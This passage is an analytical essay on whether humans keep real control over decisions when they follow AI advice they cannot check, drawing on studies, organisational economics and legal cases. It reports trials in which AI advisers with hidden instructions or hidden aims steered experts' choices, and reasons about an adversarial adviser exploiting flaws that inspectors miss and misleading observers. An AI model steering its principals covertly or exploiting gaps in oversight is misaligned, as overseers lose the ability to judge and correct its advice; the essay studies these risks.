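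Commenters also disagreed about what counts as successful checking. One wrote that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers do not have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if the penalty for missing one were death. Another answered that the same penalty for including an error would leave nobody feeling competent to write papers either. High stakes therefore make both jobs harder, and checking may still be easier. But the ministry needs reliable checking, and checking a plan can be far easier than producing one and still not be reliable enough.

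### What experts can judge without a test

When there is no quick way to test advice, people often ask experts what they think of it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research fellowship run by the AI company Anthropic, measured how well experts agree in one such field, AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored research proposals written by an AI model. Since no objective answers existed, the study measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of others who had judged them separately. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

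The researchers' first judgments agreed 53% of the time. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement across all confidence levels was 49% afterwards, so discussion alone did not help. When researchers reported strong confidence in a revised judgment, it agreed with the judgments of researchers outside the pair 68% of the time, but this covers only 65 of 353 comparisons.

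A simple model shows what these figures might mean for accuracy. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability q. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

Agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement rate of 53% then corresponds to a q of about 0.62, and 68% corresponds to 0.80. Experts like these would pick the worse proposal 38% of the time at first, and 20% of the time when they were confident after discussion. The true error rates may be higher, because researchers in a small field may share the same mistakes, which would increase agreement without increasing accuracy.

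Baig and colleagues also analysed recordings of the discussions to find out why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. More time or a better-read colleague could resolve both kinds of disagreement. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. Settling those disagreements would probably require an experiment. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and ease of progress differently, so they could have agreed on every fact and still preferred different proposals.

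The study probably makes expert judgment look worse than it would be at the ministry. The researchers had 90 minutes to read about 15 proposals before the discussion, or about six minutes each, while the ministry could give its experts weeks. The researchers were also choosing between proposals that might both be reasonable, which can be harder than spotting a terrible one. When a confident researcher's revised scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, agreement rose to 83%, though this is based on only 19 pairs. So experts may be better at recognising large differences in quality, as long as those differences are visible in the written proposals.

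When advice can't be tested quickly, one expert's approval is weak evidence that it is good. The ministry would learn more by asking several experts to judge the plan separately, record their confidence and then explain their disagreements. It should also expect them to have no firm opinion about many of the steps. AI models could not yet replace expert judgment in this study. The best one, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the final set of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

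### Checkability as a matter of degree

Premise 1 divides questions into those that people can check and those that they cannot, but most questions fall somewhere in between. Let f be the chance that a recommendation has a serious flaw before anyone inspects it, and d the chance that an inspection would detect the flaw if there were one. If the inspectors never reject a sound recommendation, the chance that an approved one is flawed is

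f(1 − d) / (1 − fd)

Suppose f is 10%. Inspectors who detect 90% of serious flaws reduce the risk to about 1.1%, and inspectors who detect half of them reduce it to about 5.3%. If a recommendation is completely uncheckable, d is 0 and the risk remains 10% however long inspectors spend on it.

The value of d depends first on the question. The ministry might face all of the following, roughly in order from easier to harder to check:

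| Recommendation | Most useful check | Flaw that could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| A protein that binds to the virus | Test it in a laboratory | Side effects in patients |
| A three-week school closure | Try it in one district | Families travelling to districts with open schools |
| A new vaccine formula | Run a one-year trial | Harm that appears after five years |
| The full 400-step plan | Ask several experts to review it | Steps that are safe separately but harmful together |

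A check must also finish before the decision is due. A one-year vaccine trial has a high d for harm that appears within months, but it can't help a ministry that must decide by Friday. Helpers can raise d by noticing what the minister would miss. A toxicologist might recognise a dangerous ingredient, and other AI systems might find faults that no human expert would. But adding more people with the same training may barely raise d, since they may all overlook the same flaw.

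The adviser's motives can change d even if the question, the time and the helpers stay the same, because an adversarial adviser uses only the flaws that inspectors miss. The ministry therefore cannot work out how well it can check a plan without some view of the motives of the system that wrote it. Yudkowsky warns in *AGI Ruin* that people cannot determine those motives just by watching how a system behaves, because a system that understood its situation could behave so as to mislead them.

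## Whether people follow advice they cannot check

A ministry that cannot check a recommendation can still ignore it. Premise 2 of the control argument holds that people seldom ignore advice they cannot check. Experiments can test this, and the most informative ones vary the advice at random, because a record of approvals does not show how much the adviser influenced the decisions.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

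People usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, 2026) tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had.

Each analyst received data about a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service or end it. The service was worth extending only if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%, but the board had not said how to measure productivity. The analysts worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. They had the final say on the methods and the recommendation, so the agent only advised on those choices.

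Four choices of method came up along the way, each with two defensible options. For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told it to make the best honest case for that option, without inventing data or hiding unwelcome results, and allowed it to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts knew nothing about the coin flips. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), gave the results for each choice:

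| Choice | The two options | Analysts who took the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | By how they changed after joining, or directly with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Those enrolled in the service, or all members | 81% |

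Overall, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They chose option A about 86% of the time when the agent favoured A and about 14% of the time when it favoured B, so the agent's degree of control was 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.83). Even 0.60 is high for an adviser with no right to decide.

Expertise offered little protection. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI made no reliable difference. Having an opinion beforehand did not help much either. In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent gave its own. Analysts changed their minds in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed and 6% of those where it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent built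 the model as requested, then argued for changing two of the choices, and the analyst agreed.

More often, the analysts had not yet stated a preference. The German site KIberblick, in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), reported that the agent gave its view first on 77% of the choices. On 39%, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compared this to anchoring, in which the first figure or proposal in a discussion tends to pull later judgments towards it.

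The agent also took a randomly chosen side on the final recommendation, but it had less influence there. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of the analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when it favoured ending the service. In a trial this small, that difference could be due to chance. By then the analysts had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, which left less room for judgment.

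But the earlier choices had shaped that estimate. Each could move it by several percentage points, enough to push it across the threshold. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service just from the sides the agent had taken. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Similarly, a minister could decide for herself whether to adopt a plan after the system had chosen how to count infections and which districts to compare.

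### What the analysts said afterwards

When the researchers later asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The analysts may have been honest. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and someone convinced by an argument can reasonably repeat it without naming its source. Still, a supervisor reading their explanations would have had little idea how much the agent had influenced the work. Their confidence would have been no more informative. Those who always sided with the agent rated their confidence at 71 out of 100 on average, and those who sided against it at least once averaged 73. Turner (2026) observed in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on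 AI does not fully reveal its influence.

The trial cannot show how many analysts were persuaded by the agent's arguments and how many simply deferred to it. The coin flip settled the choice in both cases, since the agent could have argued just as readily for the other option, so the degree of control is the same.

### What the trial leaves open

Both methods were defensible, so the trial does not show experts accepting bad advice. The analysts may even have been sensible to accept the agent's preference and save time for questions with a right answer. They might have rejected a method that was plainly wrong.

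The result is still somewhat relevant to recommendations people cannot check. People who can't detect a flaw can't tell a flawed option from a defensible one, so they would probably follow both at about the same rate unless something else made them suspicious. The main doubt is whether they would be as willing to follow the advice when more was at stake. The analysts were advising a fictional cooperative, whereas a minister choosing a vaccine for a whole country might refuse any that her chemists could not explain.

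The trial has other limits. It used a single task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Because the effect is so large, the late registration probably matters less than the artificial task.

AI agents don't normally have orders to take a side either, but they can still have strong preferences. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If several teams use the same model, they could reach the same conclusion and mistake it for independent agreement. This would make it less useful for the ministry to ask several experts to judge a plan separately, a safeguard that otherwise looks promising.

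Reviewing the finished work may not reveal the influence either. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers at Stanford University gave AI agents different personas and asked them to analyse the same data. The agents often reached opposite conclusions that matched their personas' beliefs. Even so, 78% of their reports passed review by a majority of independent human experts. The reviewers could find little wrong because each analysis used defensible methods, and the bias lay in the agent's choice of methods.

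The agent's help also had clear benefits. Eleven other analysts did the task without AI, and six of them made serious errors in method or code. Only three of the 50 who used the agent made such errors, and their median time was 65 minutes rather than 90. The 11 chose to work without AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, analysts who gave up much of their control over judgment calls may have got more reliable work in return, which would give them a good reason to keep giving up that control.

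### When the advice is bad

Other experiments have tested advice that people should have rejected. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes one by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues, published in September 2026. The 233 participants considered everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI adviser. One adviser was neutral, and two had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option.

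The misaligned advisers multiplied the odds that people would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight. Preferences shifted by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and up to 20 in emotional ones. Most participants still found these advisers helpful. In the financial decisions, 86.8% said this about one misaligned adviser and 78.9% about the other, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one.

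Unlike the analysts' trial, this one found that following the adviser made people's choices worse. However, the participants were judging imaginary situations with nothing to lose, and some of the flaws could be checked. For example, one of the worse options was a product that did not exist, which a quick search might have revealed. The result therefore shows that people often follow bad advice without checking it, including some they could have checked.

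Premise 2 also depends on whether people are willing to set a question aside when they don't know the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested this in five experiments. Access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, even though the advice was usually wrong. When nothing depended on accuracy, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

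When the researchers paid participants for accuracy, the participants asked the AI for advice less often and got more answers right. They also admitted ignorance somewhat more often, but the payments only partly restored their willingness to do so. This is mildly encouraging for the ministry, because high stakes may make officials more careful, though probably not enough to set aside every recommendation they cannot judge.

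### When people refuse good advice

A large body of research finds that people follow advice too little. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people rejected about two thirds of the AI advice that correctly contradicted their first judgment. Psychologists have long seen a similar pattern, called discounting, with human advisers: people tend to give their own first estimate more weight than the adviser's.

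Discounting weakens an adviser's influence without removing it. Suppose the ministry thinks a district needs 100,000 doses of vaccine and always moves 30% of the way from its own figure towards the system's. If the system recommends 130,000, the ministry sends 109,000. An adversarial adviser could get 130,000 sent by recommending 200,000, but only if it could predict the discount and the exaggerated figure still looked believable.

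People may also turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, a reaction called algorithm aversion. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) cites experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) in which many people preferred a human forecaster even after watching the algorithm do better. But it also cites work by Logg and colleagues (2019) in which people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person.

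The two findings are compatible if people start out trusting an algorithm and lose that trust when they see it fail. In that case, aversion protects people least when they cannot check the advice, because they do not see the failures. With the slow-acting vaccine, officials would have no reason to distrust the system for five years.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) supports this explanation. In its first experiment, participants learned the right answer after each question, and they soon adjusted their reliance on the AI based on its accuracy. But the AI was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong, which suggests that people were learning from the feedback and could not recognise errors from the advice itself. According to the paper, such prompt and clear feedback may be rarest where over-reliance is most worrying.

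People can follow advice too much and too little in the same experiment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that drew on several types of data and was right 75% of the time. They overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct in about two thirds of those trials. They rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they could tell the two apart somewhat, but not well.

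The researchers also tried giving people more information. When the AI gave only its overall advice, participants correctly followed or overrode it 61.8% of the time. With separate advice from each type of data and an explanation, this rose to 66.9%. The improvement came entirely from following the AI more often. Participants accepted more of its correct advice (77.4%, up from 67.8%) but caught fewer of its errors (35.4%, down from 43.8%). Someone who followed every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time, better than the average in either group.

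Premise 2 is therefore false as a general rule, because people refuse a lot of advice. They refuse it most readily when they already have an opinion or have seen the adviser fail. A ministry given a 400-step plan may have no opinion of its own and may never have seen the adviser fail. Refusing also does little to protect people, because much of the advice they refuse is good.

The analysts in the farming trial were more willing to follow advice than the people in Berger's datasets, even when they began with an opinion. This may be because the agent argued its case in conversation and was already doing the work, or because neither option was wrong, so the analysts had less reason to defend their first choice. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

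### Trust at work

Most evidence from outside laboratories is weaker because it is self-reported. In August 2026, the research and media company Charter surveyed 5,002 US office workers who use AI in their jobs. Among managers, 34.8% said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, as did 32.8% of executives and 16.3% of employees who managed nobody (Peck, 2026, *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*).

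Brian Elliott, who co-wrote the report, suggested that leaders mostly need summaries and high-level answers, which AI handles well, while other employees deal with details where its gaps show. He also noted that leaders are under pressure to have quick answers to everything.

*Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports that 81% of executives and 71% of workers said they always or usually checked AI output before using it. Executives were also 3.3 times as likely as workers to use output they doubted. Elliott thinks executives are less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake. If he is right, the people with the most authority may have the least personal reason to refuse advice they can't judge.

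Peck noted that the survey measured how much executives said they trusted AI, not whether they followed it on important decisions. Only a third of them said they trusted it more than themselves. Other groups are more wary. In a separate survey that Batchelder cites, 69% of employed Americans aged 14 to 29 said they trusted work done without AI more than work done with its help.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno find the same gap in research on health, legal and financial advice. Most studies record what people intend to do or say they do, and few observe them relying on AI in decisions that matter. The two authors therefore think it is too early to say how common this reliance is.

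People seem to distinguish between asking an AI for advice and letting it act. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 participants three AI advisers responding to everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for family. One adviser matched the participant's values in both its recommendation and its reasons, and another matched them only in its recommendation. The third reasoned from the participant's values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. When choosing which adviser to ask, participants most often picked the third.

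The participants then imagined using the same advisers for new tasks. They rejected all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult, and in 38% of choices about whom to let act on their behalf. The extra caution about letting an adviser act makes sense if people expect to judge advice before anything happens. But if they would follow advice they cannot judge, consulting an adviser exposes them to much the same risk they are trying to avoid. The study does not show how often this happens, because nobody had to act on any advice.

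### Why better advisers are harder to refuse

Refusing advice does more harm as the adviser gets better. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) compared the AI system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases, in which both asked questions and ordered tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

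In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), Microsoft reported that in an earlier test the system diagnosed up to 85% of cases from the same journal, while 21 doctors managed 19.9%. The doctors could not use textbooks or search engines or consult colleagues, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out, and this made them look worse. The 2026 study gave physicians reference materials, and the AI still did far better.

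Suppose a hospital gives its physicians such a system as an adviser for very hard cases. Physicians who overrode it at random would lose accuracy. With the study's figures of 83% accuracy for the AI and 36% for physicians, using their own diagnosis in one case out of five would lower their accuracy by 0.2 × (0.83 − 0.36), or about 9 percentage points, to about 74%. If the AI were right only 40% of the time, the same habit would lower it by less than one point. A hospital that lets physicians override the AI without good grounds therefore harms more patients as the AI improves.

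A physician who disagrees with the AI also has reason to doubt their own judgment. If the physician's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the AI alone is right in 0.83 × 0.64, or about 53%, of these hard cases, and the physician alone is right in 0.36 × 0.17, or about 6%. So when exactly one of them is right, the AI is right about nine times out of ten. If they tend to fail on the same cases, the AI's share is even higher.

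The Microsoft study compared the AI with physicians but did not test physicians who had its advice. Physicians with the advice might do better than either alone if they could recognise the AI's mistakes, or worse than the AI if they rejected too much good advice. The results show why a physician would feel pressure to follow the advice, but the study did not measure how many would follow it.

The pressure to follow the system would be the same whatever caused its errors. A hospital that knew only the 83% figure could not tell whether the system got the other 17% wrong by accident or on purpose. Either way, a physician who could not spot the errors would get more diagnoses right by always following the system.

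## When advice counts as a decision in organisations and in law

Physicians at a hospital may always follow a diagnostic system's advice and still have the right to overrule it. Philosophers, economists and judges studied the difference between having the right to decide and controlling the decision long before such systems existed. Economists call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over what happens "real authority".

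### Hobbes on counsel and command

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes observed that people confuse advice with commands because both can take the form "Do this". He wrote that someone giving a command offers no reason except that he wants it done, while someone giving advice argues from the benefit to the listener. Hobbes concluded that a person can have a duty to obey a command, for example after promising to obey, but never a duty to follow advice, because ignoring good advice hurts only himself. If he promises to follow the advice, it becomes a command.

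Under this test, the ministry's 400-step plan is counsel as long as the minister may reject it. If a law required her to adopt the system's recommendations, the plan would become a command. But the test depends on a promise to follow the advice, so it does not cover a minister who has promised nothing and approves every plan because she has no grounds for refusing.

Hobbes knew that advice could be dangerous even when no one had promised to follow it. He compared a state's advisers to a person's memory, but saw an important difference. People learn from objects that have no interests of their own, whereas advisers often have private aims that make their advice "always suspected". An AI system differs from a thermometer in much the same way, since it may have aims that affect its advice.

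He said a ruler should choose advisers whose interests do not conflict with his own, and that they should reason plainly from evidence, without metaphors or appeals to the authority of books. The ruler should also hear them one at a time, so that he can interrupt and examine their reasons, because speeches in a large assembly tend to dazzle him. These precautions work only if the ruler can follow the reasons.

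### When the person in charge knows too little

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) explained how an adviser can gain control without any promise. They noted that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate it, and that those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

In their model, a principal, such as a chief executive, has the right to decide, and an agent, such as a division manager, recommends a project. There are at least three possible projects, which all look the same until someone investigates, and some would do serious damage. The principal has a probability E of learning what every project would yield, and otherwise learns nothing. The same is true of the agent, with probability e.

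If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his favourite and she approves it. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The agent therefore decides with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose the agent is informed 90% of the time:

| Who determines the outcome | Principal often informed (E = 0.6) | Principal rarely informed (E = 0.02) |
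|---|---|---|
| Principal | 60% | 2% |
| Agent | 36% | 88% |
| Neither, so no project | 4% | 10% |

The principal has exactly the same rights in both columns.

If the principal delegated the decision, the agent would decide whenever he was informed, which is 90% of the time. When only the principal was informed, she would suggest her favourite project and the agent would accept it. So who has the right to decide matters only when both are informed, which happens with probability E × e, or 54% of the time in the first column and 1.8% in the second. For a principal who can hardly ever judge the proposals, keeping the right to decide changes almost nothing, as in premise 4 of the control argument.

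### Why she approves

The principal approves projects she cannot judge because she expects to gain from them. Let B be her profit from her own favourite project, and let α be the share of that profit she can expect, on average, from the agent's favourite. If learning costs her g(E), her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

Suppose B is 100 and α is 0.3. Approving the agent's proposal is then worth 30 on average, refusing it is worth nothing, and picking a project blindly could be disastrous. Her best choice is therefore to approve, even though the agent will often recommend a project that suits him better than it suits her.

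This reasoning requires α to be greater than zero, meaning that the agent's favourite project must be good for the principal on average, even if the two want different things. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which the agent might be tempted by a project that would lose the principal money. She should then approve only after the agent has given her verifiable information that rules that project out. If she cannot check the agent's recommendation, she risks approving the project that loses her money.

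A ministry may not know whether α is positive for its AI system. Suppose a sound plan gains the ministry 100 and one with a hidden catastrophe loses it 10,000. Approving a plan that nobody can check is then worthwhile only if the chance of a catastrophe is below about 1%. If the system is adversarial, the ministry should refuse every plan it cannot check. The model explains why a sensible principal follows a well-informed subordinate who roughly shares her interests, but it does not justify following an AI system with unknown aims.

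### Why better advisers get less scrutiny

The model also predicts how much the principal will investigate. She keeps learning until the benefit of a little more knowledge equals its cost:

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

The left side is the benefit, which shrinks as the agent becomes better informed or his interests move closer to hers, because his proposals are then more likely to be good without her help.

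Suppose that the burden of learning rises with the square of E, and that without an agent the principal would learn enough to judge 80% of the time. With an agent who is informed 90% of the time and an α of 0.5, she learns enough 44% of the time, and the agent decides about half of all cases. If α rises to 0.9, she learns enough only 15% of the time, and the agent decides 76% of cases. A principal who only believed that α had risen would cut back on learning just as much, and would then be less likely to discover her mistake.

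Overload and urgency have similar effects. Aghion and Tirole mention the large conglomerates of the 1960s, whose headquarters reportedly took on more businesses than they could understand or influence. When a decision is urgent, the principal investigates less, because delay shortens the time in which the project can earn money. If she trusts the agent enough, she approves his proposal without checking it.

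A firm may accept this loss of control because, in the model, delegation has two main benefits. People put more effort into finding good projects when they don't expect their boss to overrule them, and they are more willing to take a job that lets them make decisions that matter to them. Neither benefit clearly applies to an AI system, so a ministry that keeps the right to decide gives up less than a firm would. But that right is of little use to the ministry on questions it cannot judge.

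### Choosing the options

An adviser can also gain control by choosing which options the decision-maker sees. Taejin Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that a system that proposes the options and describes their trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still sign off on the decision.

Suppose the ministry's system evaluates 50 plans and shows the minister three. She compares them carefully and makes up her own mind, so the system has little control over which of the three she picks, but complete control over whether she considers any of the other 47. An auditor who looked only at her final choice would miss most of the system's influence.

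Park, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, is mainly concerned with the companies that train these systems. An organisation that relies on a commercial AI model delegates some of its judgment to the model, and the vendor has already limited what the model will recommend. Park calls this "stacked delegation". The organisation can rewrite its instructions to the model but cannot undo the training.

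In Park's formal model, the vendor's training limits how far a system's recommendations can move from their usual pattern. If the system normally favours an option with probability p, where p is at least one half, then getting it to favour the alternative requires a shift of at least

½ ln[1 / (4p(1 − p))]

This is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The required shift is 0.51 when p is 90% and 1.61 when p is 99%, so a strong default is much harder to reverse than a moderate one.

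Park tested this with 20 business dilemmas. In each, one option fitted the values that vendors train into their models, such as safety and honesty, and the other served a business aim, such as profit. In one dilemma, contamination at a food factory was below the legal limit but rising, and the company could either keep producing and monitor the levels or halt production to find the source. Each model answered every dilemma 50 times under neutral wording, and 50 times each under pressure from shareholders, from a financial crisis and from competitors.

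| Model | Dilemmas in which it initially favoured the vendor's values | Cases in which pressure reversed that preference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 67% |
| Llama after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 2% |

The clearest evidence comes from two versions of Llama, an open model from Meta, because they differ only in the training that followed the initial stage. That later training also changed whose interests the model put first. When ranking five groups with a stake in a business decision, the version with only the initial training put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time, while the version with further training put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers first 42%. A company that asked either version for a ranking would get these priorities without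 having chosen them.

A firm preference is often what an organisation should want, especially when the alternative is to keep selling food with rising contamination. The experiment also used small models, far less capable than today's best, and no managers took part. It is good evidence that training affects which recommendations an organisation can get, but the claim that control over the options gives a system real authority rests mostly on theory.

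### A credit score as a decision

Aghion and Tirole noticed that legal specialists were increasingly interested in real authority. Some argued that a parent company with only a few subsidiaries should bear more responsibility for the harm those subsidiaries cause, presumably because it can watch them more closely. Since then, courts and regulators have had to apply the distinction between formal and real authority to automated advice.

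*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and explained its method in broad terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

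SCHUFA was in effect claiming to be an adviser. The claim mattered because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The article applies if three conditions hold: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

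The Court held that calculating a score can be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore played a determining role, even though SCHUFA had no right to grant or refuse loans.

The judges also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, which would not have decided anything, or from the bank, which generally would not know how SCHUFA calculates the score. Treating the score as a decision closes this gap. Such scoring is now unlawful unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards.

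According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concluded that bank staff could take part in the process without changing the result, because they almost always followed the score.

The Court's test is close to premise 3 of the control argument, because it depends on what settles the outcome and little on who signs. But it is not an exact measure of control, because banks might have refused many of the same applicants without the score. The judges did not need one, because they aimed to protect applicants and decide who owed them an explanation.

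They also did not ask whether bank employees could judge the score. An employee who checked every score carefully and agreed with nearly all of them would produce the same pattern of refusals as one who checked nothing.

### A minister who let another minister decide

English courts have asked whether the person with the right to decide has really used it. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the housing minister had the right to decide a company's appeal for permission to extract gravel from farmland. His policy was to refuse permission for land of this kind if the agriculture minister objected. The agriculture minister did object, so the housing minister refused.

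Mr Justice Willis struck down the refusal. He accepted that ministers may have planning policies and that courts should not interfere with them, but he found that this policy had stopped the housing minister from using his own judgment and had in effect let the agriculture minister decide.

The housing minister was at fault because he had committed himself in advance to following the agriculture minister's view. Nobody had to show that this view was wrong, or that the housing minister was unable to judge it. This resembles Hobbes's point that a promise to follow counsel turns it into a command, although the housing minister committed himself through a policy rather than a promise.

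English law still allows officials to rely on experts. In 2005, Ealing council in London challenged the Audit Commission, a public body that rated councils, for relying on a performance assessment by a third party. The case cited *Lavender*, but the Commission eventually won, because the third party had the appropriate skills. It can therefore be hard to distinguish using an expert's assessment from surrendering the decision.

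A health minister who announced that she would adopt every plan her AI system recommended would be in much the same position as the housing minister in 1970. If she announced no such policy, but read each plan and approved it because she could find nothing wrong, a challenger would have a harder case. She could say that she had considered the plan and decided to trust an expert. The court would have to decide whether that counts as using her own judgment when she had no way to recognise a bad plan.

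### Clinicians who can review the basis

A US rule comes closer to premise 1 because it deals directly with whether people can check advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that advises health professionals if it meets four criteria. Under the fourth, one of the software's purposes must be to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when treating a patient.

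The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026), describes how developers can meet this criterion. They should explain in plain language what information the software uses, how they developed it and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also flag missing or unusual patient information. The guidance isn't binding, so developers may use another approach that satisfies the Act.

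One of the FDA's examples is software that lists treatments for a patient with kidney failure. The software names the medical guidelines it uses and describes how the patient's details match their criteria. A doctor with enough time and training can read the guidelines, compare them with the patient's record and notice a mismatch.

The FDA excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from the exemption, because professionals are unlikely to have enough time to review its reasoning. Software that predicts a patient's general risk of heart disease might avoid regulation, but software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours would not. In its guidance, the FDA also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which gets worse when people have to act quickly. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS)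 Software Guidance* (2026) noted that the FDA still had not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

Another criterion concerns the form of the advice. Software may give professionals a list of options, even a ranked one, but the FDA does not regard a single specific instruction as support for their judgment. If only one option is medically appropriate, the agency says it will not enforce the device rules against software that recommends just that option, provided it meets the other criteria. A list lets a doctor compare treatments, but as Park's argument suggests, the software still controls which ones appear and in what order.

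Software that fails the fourth criterion can still be legal. It remains a medical device, so the FDA may require evidence that it is safe and effective before hospitals can use it. A regulator can therefore check the software when the doctor cannot check its advice.

The main weakness of the fourth criterion is that it concerns what the software is for, so software can meet it even if a doctor never opens the explanation. The FDA says that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for the software's advice, but it does not expect this of all developers. Some explanations may also reveal little about the case at hand. For example, if a system finds patterns in millions of records, a doctor who reads a summary of its clinical studies learns how often it was right about other patients. Experiments can test whether more detailed explanations help people judge advice.

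### Would a signature be enough?

Suppose an official signs whatever an AI system recommends and has no means of judging it. The three legal tests come from different fields, and none was written for a national epidemic plan, but their reasoning leads to different answers:

| Test | What it depends on | Would the official's signature be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | How strongly the final decision follows the automated output | No, if the output settles almost every case |
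| *Lavender* | Whether the official used his or her own judgment | No, if a policy commits the official to following the advice; otherwise unclear |
| FDA | Whether the software is meant to let professionals review the basis for its advice | No, if it gives no basis they can review or leaves them no time; otherwise possibly yes |

All three depend to some extent on more than who signed the decision. A developer or official cannot turn an automated decision into a human one just by adding a person to sign it at the end.

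The tests would catch different failures, though. The SCHUFA test would catch an official who approves everything out of habit, but could miss one who refuses a third of the recommendations at random. The FDA's test would catch software that gives no reasons, but could miss software whose reasons look complete while leaving out a serious flaw, such as the one in the slow-acting vaccine. The test in *Lavender* would catch an open commitment to obey, but an official can easily avoid the test by never writing that commitment down.

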